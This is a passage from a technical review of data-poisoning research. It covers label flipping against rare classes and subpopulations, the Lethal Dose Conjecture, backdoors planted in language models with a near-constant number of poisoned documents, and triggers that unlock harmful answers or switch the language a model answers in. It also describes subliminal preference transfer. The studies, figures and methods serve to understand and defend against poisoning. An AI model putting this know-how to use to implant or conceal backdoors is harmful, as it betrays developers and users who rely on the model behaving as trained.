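The main experiments on MNIST used all the images of the digit 0 and a smaller number of images of each of the other nine digits, the same for all nine. At an imbalance ratio of 200, each of those nine had about 30 training images. The attack stamped a pattern on some images of the rare digits and relabelled them as 0.

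With the number of poisoned images fixed at 18, attack success rose with the imbalance ratio. However, the attack might have become stronger because the dataset was smaller, not because it was less balanced. Removing images of the rare digits shrank the dataset from 60,000 images to about 6,200, which raised the poisoned share from 0.03% to 0.3%.

Lin and colleagues also kept the overall rate fixed at 0.3%, so they poisoned about 180 images in the balanced dataset and 18 at a ratio of 200. The table gives attack success rates for three trigger strengths. Strength is the distance between the stamped image and the original, computed over all pixels.

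| Trigger strength | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.7% | 37.8% | 30.5% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| 4 | 39.2% | 47.9% | 49.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

At the middle strength, success rose from 39.2% to 99.5% although the attacker used a tenth as many poisoned images. This can be explained by the poisoned images' share of the rare digits, which rose from about 0.3% to nearly 7%, rather than by their number or their share of the whole dataset. Ratios of up to 10 made only a modest difference, and most of the increase in success came between 10 and 100.

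The effect occurred with several kinds of trigger. Lin and colleagues repeated the fixed-rate comparison on MNIST with nine kinds of attack, all limited to faint triggers. All nine succeeded more often at a ratio of 200 than in balanced data, by 6 to 23 points.

Two other factors could explain part of the rise. At a ratio of 200, the network has a tenth of the data and trains for the same 50 passes, so training adjusts it far fewer times. The training data also contains about 200 times as many 0s as any other digit, so the network may output "0" whenever an image is hard to classify. A faint trigger that only made the image harder to classify would then appear to succeed.

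On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack succeeded at least 99.7% of the time at every imbalance ratio, including 1 (balanced data), so rarity could hardly raise the success rate. Lin and colleagues then used logit adjustment, a training method that offsets a network's bias toward common classes. At a ratio of 200, it lowered the success rate from 99.7% to 94.3%, so the backdoor did not depend mainly on that bias. But when they added heavy random noise to the triggered photographs, the attack still succeeded 93.1% of the time at a ratio of 200, compared with 68.3% in balanced data. Imbalance may have made the network learn the trigger more firmly, or the network may have assigned blurred and unfamiliar images to the common class.

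An experiment could isolate the effect of class share in plain-flip attacks by changing only the number of examples in the attacked class and keeping the dataset size, learning method and number of flips fixed. Neither Dahme nor Lin and colleagues ran such an experiment.

### Small groups inside larger classes

A group can be rare even when its class is common. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, attacked such groups in photographs, film reviews and census records. Their attacker cannot see or alter the training set, but has a separate sample of similar data and can add new examples to the set. The attack has three steps:

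1. The attacker trains a network on the sample and sorts the examples into 100 clusters, according to how similar they look to the network's last layer.
2. The attacker picks one cluster and takes examples of it from the sample.
3. The attacker gives all these examples the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the strength of an attack by dividing the number of added examples by the number of group members already in the training set. At a strength of 1, the group has one false label for every true one. They measured the damage as the fall in accuracy on new members of the group.

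On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images, equal to about 0.5% of the 25,000 training photographs, lowered accuracy on one group by 74 percentage points. On UTKFace, where the network classified photographs of faces by gender, adding 29 images, equal to about 0.4% of the 7,000 training photographs, lowered accuracy on another group by 50 points. But both attacks had a strength of 1, so half of the labels in each of these groups were false.

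Both figures are for the most damaged group. The table shows how quickly the average damage falls as more groups are included, again at a strength of 1.

| Data and network | Worst group | Average of worst 5 | Average of worst 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, VGG-16 | 74 points | 62 points | 52 points |
| UTKFace faces, VGG-16 | 50 points | 39 points | 33 points |
| Census records, small network | 38 points | 34 points | 24 points |
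| Film reviews, BERT | 20 points | 13 points | 8 points |

Jagielski and colleagues give no figure for a typical group, which must have suffered less than the worst ten. In a separate test on ten UTKFace groups, the average damage was 24 points. Picking the worst groups after the experiment also exaggerates the damage, because some of them rank worst partly by bad luck. The groups had few test members, so a single error could change a group's accuracy noticeably. A UTKFace group with 29 training images would have about 25 test images, and each error would change its accuracy by 4 points. When the researchers grouped faces by age and ethnicity, the most damaged group lost exactly 40 points at strengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, a result one would expect from a group with only five or ten test images.

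The damage depended on the share of false labels, but less sharply than it would have if the network had simply used the most common label in each group. In that case, a strength of 0.5, or one false label for every two true ones, would have had no effect, and a strength of 2 would have changed every answer. On CIFAR-10, the five worst groups lost an average of 29 points at a strength of 0.5, 62 points at 1 and 63 points at 2. Some answers therefore changed even when true labels outnumbered false ones. No group's accuracy fell to zero, even at a strength of 2, evidently because the network still classified some members correctly from what it had learned from other images.

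Jagielski and colleagues also varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400, which changes the average group size eightfold, and found little difference in the damage. Because they added examples in proportion to group size, this suggests that the share of false labels within a group matters more than their number, at least over that range. However, they do not give the figures, and with 400 clusters some groups had no members in the test set.

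The attacks were less precise than the percentages suggest. Outside the attacked group, accuracy fell by an average of 1.3 points for the five worst CIFAR-10 groups and 2.9 points for the five worst UTKFace groups. In a UTKFace test set of 6,054 faces, 2.9% is about 175 extra errors. If the attacked groups made up the same share of the test set as of the training set, each had about 33 test images and about 13 extra errors. Some of the extra errors outside the group may come from ordinary variation between training runs, but a developer who knew the usual accuracy might well notice a fall of 2.9 points.

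The attack did much more damage when the attacker knew the victim's network. When Jagielski and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network from the victim's, the damage to the five worst groups at a strength of 1 fell from 62 points to 16. The damage also stayed at about 16 points when they halved or doubled the number of false labels, which would be surprising if those labels were the only cause.

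### Why groups of similar size differ

Some groups are much easier to attack than others of the same size. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) ran thousands of attacks on linear support vector machines to find out why. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets with two features, so that they could plot every example and the classifier's boundary. They also attacked groups in the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

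These experiments mainly used a stronger attack, described in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020), and none used plain label flips. The attacker first builds a target classifier that makes the desired mistakes. The attacker then finds the example on which the victim's current loss exceeds the target's loss by the most, adds it to the training set, retrains, and repeats. The added examples may have any features and any label, so they can move the decision boundary more than relabelled members of the group could.

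Rose and colleagues measured how hard each group was to attack by taking the smallest number of added examples that made the classifier misclassify at least half of the group and dividing it by the size of the clean training set. They excluded 1,602 of the 4,338 groups in the census data because the clean classifier already misclassified at least half of their members, so no attack was needed. A similar check would show whether Dahme's trucks needed an attack.

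Among the rest, difficulty depended first on how well a straight boundary could separate the two classes. In one artificial dataset where the classes overlapped heavily, the hardest group that Rose and colleagues illustrate required added examples equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a well-separated dataset, the figure ranged from about 5% for the easiest group to 36% for the hardest. Two groups in that dataset were about the same size and distance from the boundary, and the clean classifier recognised every member of both, but one required twice as many added examples as the other.

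Such groups differed in how much an attack would worsen the classifier's fit to the rest of the data. For each group, Rose and colleagues searched for a classifier that got at least half of the group wrong but otherwise fitted the clean data as well as possible. They then calculated how much higher its loss on the clean data was than the clean classifier's. A small difference means that the boundary can move to misclassify the group with little effect on other examples. In both the artificial and the census data, this difference correlated strongly with how hard the group was to attack. A group surrounded by examples that the classifier separates confidently is hard to attack because the boundary cannot reach it without also misclassifying its neighbours.

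The difficulty of attacking a group did not correlate strongly with its size or with the clean classifier's accuracy or loss on it. This conflicts with NIST's rule that attacking a larger group takes proportionally more poisoned examples. But a linear classifier has a single straight boundary for all inputs, so it cannot treat a small group separately from its surroundings. Neural networks can, so the rule may be more accurate for them.

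Rose and colleagues also looked for a description of the vulnerable groups that did not depend on the classifier. For some selected census groups, difficulty was related to how many people with the same characteristics had the opposite label. They found this hard to extend to other groups.

### Larger networks and very small groups

A larger network has more freedom to treat a small group as an exception. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a figure of one artificial dataset. Poisoning a small cluster hardly moved the decision boundary of logistic regression, because nearby clusters still had correct labels. The boundary of a neural network with two layers of 300 units bent around the poisoned cluster.

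They then ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on real data, simply flipping existing labels. They used the Adult census records, 269,037 internet comments that networks classified as toxic or non-toxic, and 162,770 celebrity photographs that networks classified by gender. They defined groups by human annotations, such as the religion a comment mentions or a person's age and hair colour. They flipped half or two-thirds of the labels in one group at a time, and for the photographs they also tried four-fifths.

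On average, label flipping did more damage to larger networks. With two-thirds of a group's labels flipped, the damage was greater for the largest network than for the smallest by 89% on the census records, 45% on the comments and 22% on the photographs. With half flipped, the figures were 82%, 27% and zero. The pattern had many exceptions. On the comments, the largest network ended up no less accurate than the smallest for 11 of the 32 groups.

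Jagielski and colleagues also measured larger losses with a larger network and with more layers trained. At a strength of 1, the five worst CIFAR-10 groups lost 33 points with a small network and 62 with VGG-16. On the face photographs, the loss was 13 points when they trained only the last layer of VGG-16 and 39 when they trained every layer. The two sets of worst groups were not the same, so the comparison is approximate. VGG-16, the largest network in either study, has 134 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so neither result is much evidence about models with billions of parameters.

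Network size mattered most for medium-sized groups. Gupta and colleagues attacked a group of 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, flipping two-thirds of the labels (about 209, or 0.08% of the training data). This lowered accuracy on the group by 82 points for a medium-sized version of BERT but by only 2 points for the smallest version. The networks differed little on larger groups because all of them failed. Flipping two-thirds of the labels in a group of 30,000 comments produces 20,000 false labels, more than 7% of the data.

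Accuracy fell least in the smallest groups, by an average of 4 points for the comments and 9 points for the photographs, although the attacker flipped the same shares of labels as in the larger groups. Flipping two-thirds of a group's labels lowered accuracy by an average of 48 points for the 314 comments that mention Buddhists and 79 points for another group of 5,541 comments. Gupta and colleagues conclude that attacks on small groups defined by annotations appear infeasible, because the networks do not apply the false labels to the whole group.

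The definition of the groups may explain much of this. One of the smallest groups consists of 40 toxic comments that mention Buddhists. If an attacker relabels 27 of these as non-toxic, thousands of toxic comments about other subjects still have correct labels, and they probably contain much the same insults. A network can recognise a toxic comment without having learned anything specific about Buddhists. The group is rare, but its comments share features with many others, unlike the one-of-a-kind examples that a network has to memorise.

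Jagielski and colleagues, by contrast, mostly attacked clusters that a network already treated as distinct. They also attacked groups defined by annotations, which proved more resistant. With two false labels for every true one, the five worst annotated groups in the census data lost 20 points, and the five worst clusters lost 37. For the face photographs, with only the last layer trained, the losses were 19 and 34 points. The annotation "toxic and about Buddhists" is meaningful to a person, but an attacker who relies on it is assuming that the network has learned to treat those comments as a separate kind.

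## Does the number of flipped labels matter, or their share?

Suppose 98 false labels harm a rare class, and the developer then collects much more clean data. If the harm depends on the absolute number of false labels, the extra data will not help. If it depends on their share of the dataset, any clean data will help. If it depends on their number relative to the clean examples that counteract them, only more of those examples will help.

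Four versions of the running example show how these answers differ. Each contains the same 98 flips from rare to common.

| Dataset | Training examples | True members of the rare class | Overall flip rate | Within-class flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 200 | 0.98% | 49% |
| With 90,000 more common examples | 100,000 | 200 | 0.098% | 49% |
| With 1,800 more rare examples | 11,800 | 2,000 | 0.83% | 4.9% |
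| With 90,000 more examples in the original proportions | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.098% | 4.9% |

If only the number of flipped labels mattered, the attack would do equal damage in all four datasets. If the overall share of flipped labels mattered, adding 90,000 common-class examples would protect the rare class, while adding 1,800 rare-class examples would hardly help. If the clean examples that oppose the flipped ones mattered, only the added rare-class examples would help.

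Theory suggests that the effect of plain label flips depends on their number relative to the correctly labelled examples that oppose them. The best-known experiments on language models suggest that the absolute number matters instead, probably because those attacks use a trigger that the clean data does not contain.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples, but they don't specify the constant. Here N is the size of the training set, and n is the smallest number of clean examples from which the most data-efficient learner can classify a given input correctly with some fixed probability. Under the conjecture, an attacker with more poisoned examples than this limit allows can make the prediction no better than a guess among the classes.

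The formula assumes that a learner needs n clean examples to learn the task. If N/n of the N examples are poisoned, a random sample of n contains one poisoned example on average, so a sample of the size the learner needs is no longer reliably clean.

The conjecture assumes a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples. Each addition or removal counts as one change, so a label flip counts as two. The conjecture applies to one input at a time, because some inputs are harder to learn than others. Handwritten 1s, for instance, are usually easier than 8s, so they should tolerate more poison.

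Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, but not in general:

- **Matching groups to names.** There are m equally common classes, and the learner can already tell which examples belong together. It only has to find out which name goes with which group. This takes on the order of m clean examples, and about N/m changes defeat any learner. Each class has N/m examples, so the attack is about the size of one class.
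- **Pure memorisation.** There are m equally common inputs, and the label of one says nothing about the label of another. The learner again needs on the order of m examples, and about N/m changes are enough. That is the number of times each input appears in the data, however large its class is.
- **Overlapping bell curves.** Each of m equally common classes forms a round cloud of points. The learner needs on the order of m/Δ examples, and about NΔ/m changes are enough. Δ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much closer the input is to the centre of its own class than to the next nearest centre.

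In the bell-curve case, inputs within a class can differ widely. Δ is about 0.95 for an input 4 standard deviations closer to its own centre, but about 0.04 for one only 0.1 closer, which makes the number of changes given by the formula 24 times smaller.

A more general argument by Wang and colleagues suggests why the two quantities are inversely related. If the data from two possible worlds differ in only a small share δ of examples, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make one world look like the other by altering about δN of the N examples in a training set. So when the distinguishing examples are rarer, the learner needs more data and the attacker has to alter fewer examples.

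### What the conjecture implies for a rare class

The proved cases all involve equally common classes or inputs, so applying the conjecture to a rare class is an inference. Suppose a learner needs k examples of a class to recognise it. If the class makes up a share β of the data, a random sample must contain about n = k/β examples to include k from that class. The tolerance N/n is then about Nβ/k.

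The table compares a rare and a common class in a dataset of 100,000, assuming that both need 10 examples.

| | Class with a 0.1% share | Class with a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the dataset | 100 | 50,000 |
| Clean examples needed, n | 10,000 | 20 |
| Poisoned examples tolerated, about N/n | 10 | 5,000 |
| Tolerance as a share of the dataset | 0.01% | 5% |
| Tolerance as a share of the class | 10% | 10% |

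The rare class tolerates 500 times fewer poisoned examples, but the same share of its size. Nβ is the number of examples in the class, so the formula predicts that adding correctly labelled rare examples will protect a rare class, while adding common examples will not.

The figures of 10 and 5,000 do not predict how many random flips will break a class. The constant factor is unknown, and the conjecture's attacker has more freedom than one who can only change labels. The conjecture also concerns the worst case for a single input, whereas recall averages over the whole class. Relabelling 10 random members of a class of 100 still leaves 90 correct labels, which is usually plenty if the class is distinctive. A rare class with a distinctive sound could also need fewer examples than a common class with many varieties, which would reduce the gap.

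Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved a similar formula in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, for an attacker who targets a particular test input and can replace a share η of the training examples. They assumed that some classifier in the family the learner considers makes no errors on clean data. The lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee in the worst case is then on the order of d × η, where d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

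The theorem does not limit how much of this error falls on one class, although its use of an average over all test inputs seems to support measuring an attack by its share of the dataset. If all of the error fell on a class with share β, the guarantee would stop protecting that class once dη reached β, or after about Nβ/d replacements. This is the same formula as before, with d in place of k. An actual attack might need more replacements, because the formula shows only where the guarantee ends.

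According to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), earlier work proved that a task learnable from clean data remains learnable if the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. A fixed number of poisoned examples should therefore become harmless in a large enough dataset. Experiments on language models seem to contradict this.

### A near-constant number of documents

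Language models learn by predicting the next token, a short piece of text, in a huge collection of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount.

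They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for each of 24 combinations of model size, data and poison, for a total of 72.

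They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell about twentyfold while the attack stayed about as effective.

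In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The trigger was meant to switch the model's output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single adjustment of the model. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

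The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after a trigger in more than 80% of tests, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula the researchers fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about 17% more poisoned examples for the same 80% success rate.

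These numbers depend on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model. With a dataset of 1,000, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate sixteenfold.

The experiments also don't test how the share of flipped labels within a rare class affects the attack. In one of them, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The dataset contained harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer, harmful requests without the trigger and a refusal, and harmless instructions. The researchers always used equal numbers of the first two kinds. When they increased the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, they added only harmless instructions, which don't show the model how to treat a harmful request. In the running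 example, this corresponds to adding 90,000 common examples and no rare ones.

No clean example in that dataset paired the trigger with a refusal, so none directly contradicted the backdoor. This also resolves the apparent conflict with the theorem, which averages errors over ordinary inputs. An error that occurs only after a phrase almost nobody types has practically no effect on that average.

### An attack that depends on the share

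In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case where the share seemed to matter. They instructed a language model to feel positively about a target, such as Catholicism, and to write short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still became much more likely to name the target as their favourite.

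In one set of experiments, Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3, an open model, on mixtures of poisoned and clean answers. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers was as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40% poisoned. They contrast this result with the finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is nearly constant. However, a doubling is a much narrower test than the twentyfold and hundredfold ranges in the experiments of Souly and colleagues.

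The effect of a given number of poisoned examples also depended on the type of question. Poisoned answers to 5,000 open-ended questions, such as requests for a story, made the model name Catholicism in more than half of the tests. With 5,000 moderately open-ended questions, it did so in less than 20%.

The results probably differ because the clean data counteracted the attacks to different degrees. The backdoors depended on a trigger that the clean data did not contain, so a model could learn the attacker's rule and still fit every clean example. The attack by Draganov and colleagues aimed to change the model's behaviour everywhere, so training on any clean answer reinforced the normal behaviour that the attack was trying to change.

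One comparison fits this explanation. Poisoned answers to open-ended questions worked better when the rest of the dataset was poisoned answers to narrow questions than when it was clean ones. Either the poisoned narrow answers contributed to the attack, or the clean ones weakened it.

### Testing the explanation

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Without that instruction, the same model wrote similar lists for users with other names or no name. A copy of the model trained on both sets of lists answered most of Michael's questions in German, although the training data contained no German.

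The researchers then removed the names from all the training examples in nine versions of the experiment. The rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%. The lists were otherwise the same, so the trigger made the difference. (The effect relies on a peculiar transfer of habits between copies of one model, which label flipping does not involve.)

Evidence from other attacks is more mixed. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making a language model believe a false fact typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more if the fact is implausible. That is 8 to 40 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor, but only 2 to 12 times as many tokens, because the false-fact documents were shorter. The attacks also taught very different things, since the false facts had no trigger and the model may already have learned the opposite.

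Souly and colleagues also tested whether training on examples that contradict a backdoor weakens it. They further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that already had the German backdoor on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, whereas nearly 10,000 ordinary English examples in the original dataset had not prevented the model from learning it. The order of training may explain part of this difference, because further training on unrelated clean data also removed a backdoor in the Llama experiments, though it took about 100,000 examples.

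The share can still matter when an attack uses a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier backdoor attack on preference data (the human judgements that developers use to train chat models) that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. But in their own experiments, more clean data often made a backdoor stronger. With 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time for Michael and never for anyone else.

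They found the same effect with mislabelled images. They took a small network that could already recognise handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified 9.8% of new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 if they had the patch. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%.

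Without the clean images, the network could learn to associate the label 7 with either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. Clean images of those digits rule out the shapes, so the network associates the label with the patch. With or without the clean images, the network classified nearly all patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, so the clean data mainly affected how widely the patch worked.

Clarke and colleagues describe this process with a simple regression model. As the amount of closely matching clean data grows, the strength of the backdoor approaches

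1 / (1 + c/s),

where s is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant that reflects how reluctant the model is to rely on the trigger. The limit depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. If c is 1,500, the value they use for illustration, the limit is 25% for 500 poisoned examples and 77% for 5,000.

The formula does not cover extreme dilution. In the experiments, once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor.

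### Plain flips do meet opposition

In a plain label-flipping attack, no trigger distinguishes the relabelled trucks from other trucks, so a learner can do little more than average the labels of similar examples. The result depends on the share of false labels among those examples. If 98 of 200 trucks are labelled "car" and the other 102 are labelled "truck", that share is 49%.

The table shows the rare-class recall of the most accurate possible classifier for each of the four datasets from the start of this section, calculated with the threshold formula for random flips. The calculation assumes unlimited data in the stated proportions and class averages 4 standard deviations apart.

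| Dataset | Recall with clean labels | Recall after 98 flips | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 52% | 33 |
| With 90,000 more common examples | 67% | 30% | 37 |
| With 1,800 more rare examples | 95% | 94% | 0.3 |
| With 90,000 more examples in the original proportions | 85% | 84% | 0.6 |

The within-class flip rate separates the two harmful attacks from the two nearly harmless ones. The number of flips does not, because it is always 98. Nor does the overall flip rate, which is the same in the second and fourth datasets even though the loss is about 60 times larger in the second. Adding common examples even increases the loss, because they make a borderline input less likely to belong to the rare class.

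The calculation is for an ideal classifier, and the experiments on small groups support it only indirectly. Jagielski and colleagues found similar damage across group sizes when they added false labels in proportion to each group's size. But Gupta and colleagues found the least damage in the smallest groups, although they flipped the same share of labels in every group.

Opposition can explain both results if it includes clean examples from outside the group. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels of toxic comments about Buddhists, for example, toxic comments on other subjects kept their correct labels. The within-class flip rate is therefore only a rough measure of opposition, and it overstates the danger when a rare group shares features with other correctly labelled data.

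The share of flipped labels understates the danger when the attacker flips every example of a distinctive kind, as with the 98 trucks in rain. Their sound works much like a trigger, so adding any number of recordings of cars or trucks in dry weather should not stop the attack. The experiment with patched digits suggests that more dry-weather trucks could even help the network link the label "car" to the sound of trucks in rain, though nobody in these studies tested this with plain flips. Correctly labelled new recordings of trucks in rain would directly counteract the attack.

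The same number of flipped labels can remain effective as a dataset grows if the attacked group does not grow too. A dataset could grow this way when a developer gathers more data from the usual sources but the rare cases come from elsewhere.

### The effect of poison on overall quality

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that the poisoned share of the data predicts a different kind of harm. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with poisoned text, which contained a trigger followed by random characters or French. They compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching model trained without poison.

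The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens and C and a are fitted constants. Both constants depended on model size and training length. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether the trigger worked, so their results do not conflict with the finding that a backdoor needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples. A backdoor can work reliably while the model's performance on ordinary text hardly changes, just as a classifier can fail to recognize a rare class while its overall accuracy hardly falls.

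Their theory does include a contrast similar to that between rare and common classes. They analysed a simplified regression problem in which each training example gives information about only one of many unknown quantities. A single poisoned example can dominate the estimate of the quantity it affects when that quantity has only a few clean examples, but many clean examples dilute its effect.

For one typical setting of the model, the harm grows with the square root of the poisoned share when clean examples are scarce, and in direct proportion to it when they are plentiful. Reducing the poisoned share a hundredfold therefore reduces the harm only tenfold when clean examples are scarce, but a hundredfold when they are plentiful.

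## How does an attacker choose which labels to flip?

An attacker who can flip 98 labels may pick them at random, take them all from one class, or calculate which 98 will do the most damage once the developer trains on them. Each option requires more knowledge than the one before. Against a rare class, flipping only that class's labels does much more damage than flipping at random, and it requires no knowledge of the classifier.

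### Attacks that need little knowledge

Random flips require no knowledge of the examples or the classifier, but they do little damage. Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data*, flipped a random 10% of the labels in ten datasets of tabular data, such as medical measurements. Accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point on average. Few random flips change the labels of examples in a rare class.

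An attacker who relabels only members of one chosen class, as Dahme did with trucks, avoids this waste. In the running example, targeting the rare class puts about fifty times as many flips on it as random flipping does.

An attacker can narrow the target further without any calculation. *Clean-image Backdoor* covers tasks in which one image can have several labels, such as "car" and "person". The attacker changes the labels only of images that contain a chosen combination of objects. That combination then works as a trigger, which can make the model miss an object, misname one, or report one that is not there. Images with the combination may be a small group, like the trucks recorded in rain.

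In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) rank attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy according to what the attacker knows. Some attackers have only the training data, others also know the model and the training procedure, and a few have the test data as well. They place the label flips of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) in the first group, and report that attacks of this kind are weak and often fail on deep networks. This finding is about overall accuracy and does not cover attacks on a rare class.

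### The two-level problem

To do better, the attacker has to predict how training will respond to the false labels. Let m be the largest number of labels the attacker can flip, and S the set of examples chosen. The problem is then to

choose S, with at most m examples, to maximise the error of f(S),

where f(S) is the classifier that training produces when the labels in S are flipped.

Choosing which labels to flip is a nested optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the set S of flips that maximises a classifier's error on the true labels, given that the training algorithm minimises the loss on the recorded ones. To evaluate any S, the attacker has to train a classifier on the data with those labels flipped.

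An attacker can't try every set of labels, because the number of ways to choose even 98 examples from 10,000 has 238 digits. In 2014, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues noted in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* that finding the best set is NP-hard for support vector machines, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Published attacks therefore look for good sets instead of the best one.

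Most of these attacks maximise the error over all inputs, so they have little reason to flip rare labels. Misclassifying a rare class barely changes the overall error. To make the rare class fail, the attacker would have to maximise the error on that class alone, but the rest of the optimisation problem would stay the same.

### A worked example with ten rare members

When the class is tiny, the attacker can try every set of labels to flip. Suppose each example is a single number, with ninety common examples at the whole numbers from −89 to 0 and ten rare ones at 1 to 10. The classifier labels everything above a cut-off "rare". Training considers cut-offs halfway between neighbouring examples and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels, or the lowest if there is a tie.

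With clean labels the cut-off is 0.5. If new rare inputs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 10.5, the classifier recognises all of them.

Suppose the attacker relabels the three rare examples nearest the boundary, at 1, 2 and 3, as common. The cut-off moves to 3.5, where it fits every recorded label, and recall falls to 70%. Flips at 4, 7 and 9 would have had no effect. Moving the cut-off just past 4 would fit one more flipped label but misclassify the correctly labelled examples at 1, 2 and 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten rare examples, 75 leave the cut-off at 0.5. On average, three random flips lower recall by only 6.7 percentage points.

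The best examples to flip are slightly farther from the boundary. If the attacker flips those at 3, 4 and 5, a cut-off of 0.5 makes three errors on the recorded labels, but a cut-off of 5.5 makes only two, at 1 and 2. The trained model therefore uses 5.5, and recall falls to 50%. Three flipped labels are enough to make the model misclassify five members of the class because false labels only have to outnumber true ones between the two cut-offs.

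The table extends the calculation to more flips. It gives the fall in recall in percentage points.

| Flips out of ten | Random, on average | Nearest the boundary | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| 5 | 35 | 50 | 90 |
| 7 | 84 | 70 | 100 |

Choosing labels carefully helps an attacker most when they can flip well under half of the class. With seven flips, random choice does close to the maximum damage. Flipping the nearest seven does less, because it leaves the correct labels at 8, 9 and 10 together on the far side of the boundary.

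The result also depends on how the classifier learns. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. In this scenario, any three flips would lower its recall by exactly 30 points, so the attacker would gain nothing by choosing which labels to flip. A network that memorises isolated examples may behave more like a nearest-neighbour classifier than like one with a single cut-off.

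### Flips against support vector machines

Xiao and colleagues revised the two earliest label-flipping attacks, from 2011 and 2012, and added two more. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data and the learning method completely. The four attacks search for flips in different ways:

- **Alternating steps (2012).** The attacker looks for labels that the clean classifier would fit badly but a new classifier would fit well. The search alternates between choosing the flips for a given classifier and fitting a classifier to the given flips.
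- **Tilting the boundary (2011).** The attacker generates many candidate sets, favouring examples that the clean classifier gets right with confidence, and keeps the set that rotates the boundary most.
- **Continuous labels.** The attacker treats each label as a number that can change gradually, moves all the labels in the direction that increases the error, and converts the largest changes into flips.
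- **Growing clusters.** The attacker builds up several sets of flips by one change at a time and keeps those that raise the error most.

The first tests used two artificial datasets, one with a straight boundary between the classes and one with a curved boundary. The tests used 200 training and 800 test examples, and the attacker flipped 20 of the training labels (10%). The table shows results for a support vector machine suited to each dataset.

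| Choice of 20 flips | Test error, straight boundary | Test error, curved boundary |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Random (best of ten draws) | 5.5% | 5.9% |
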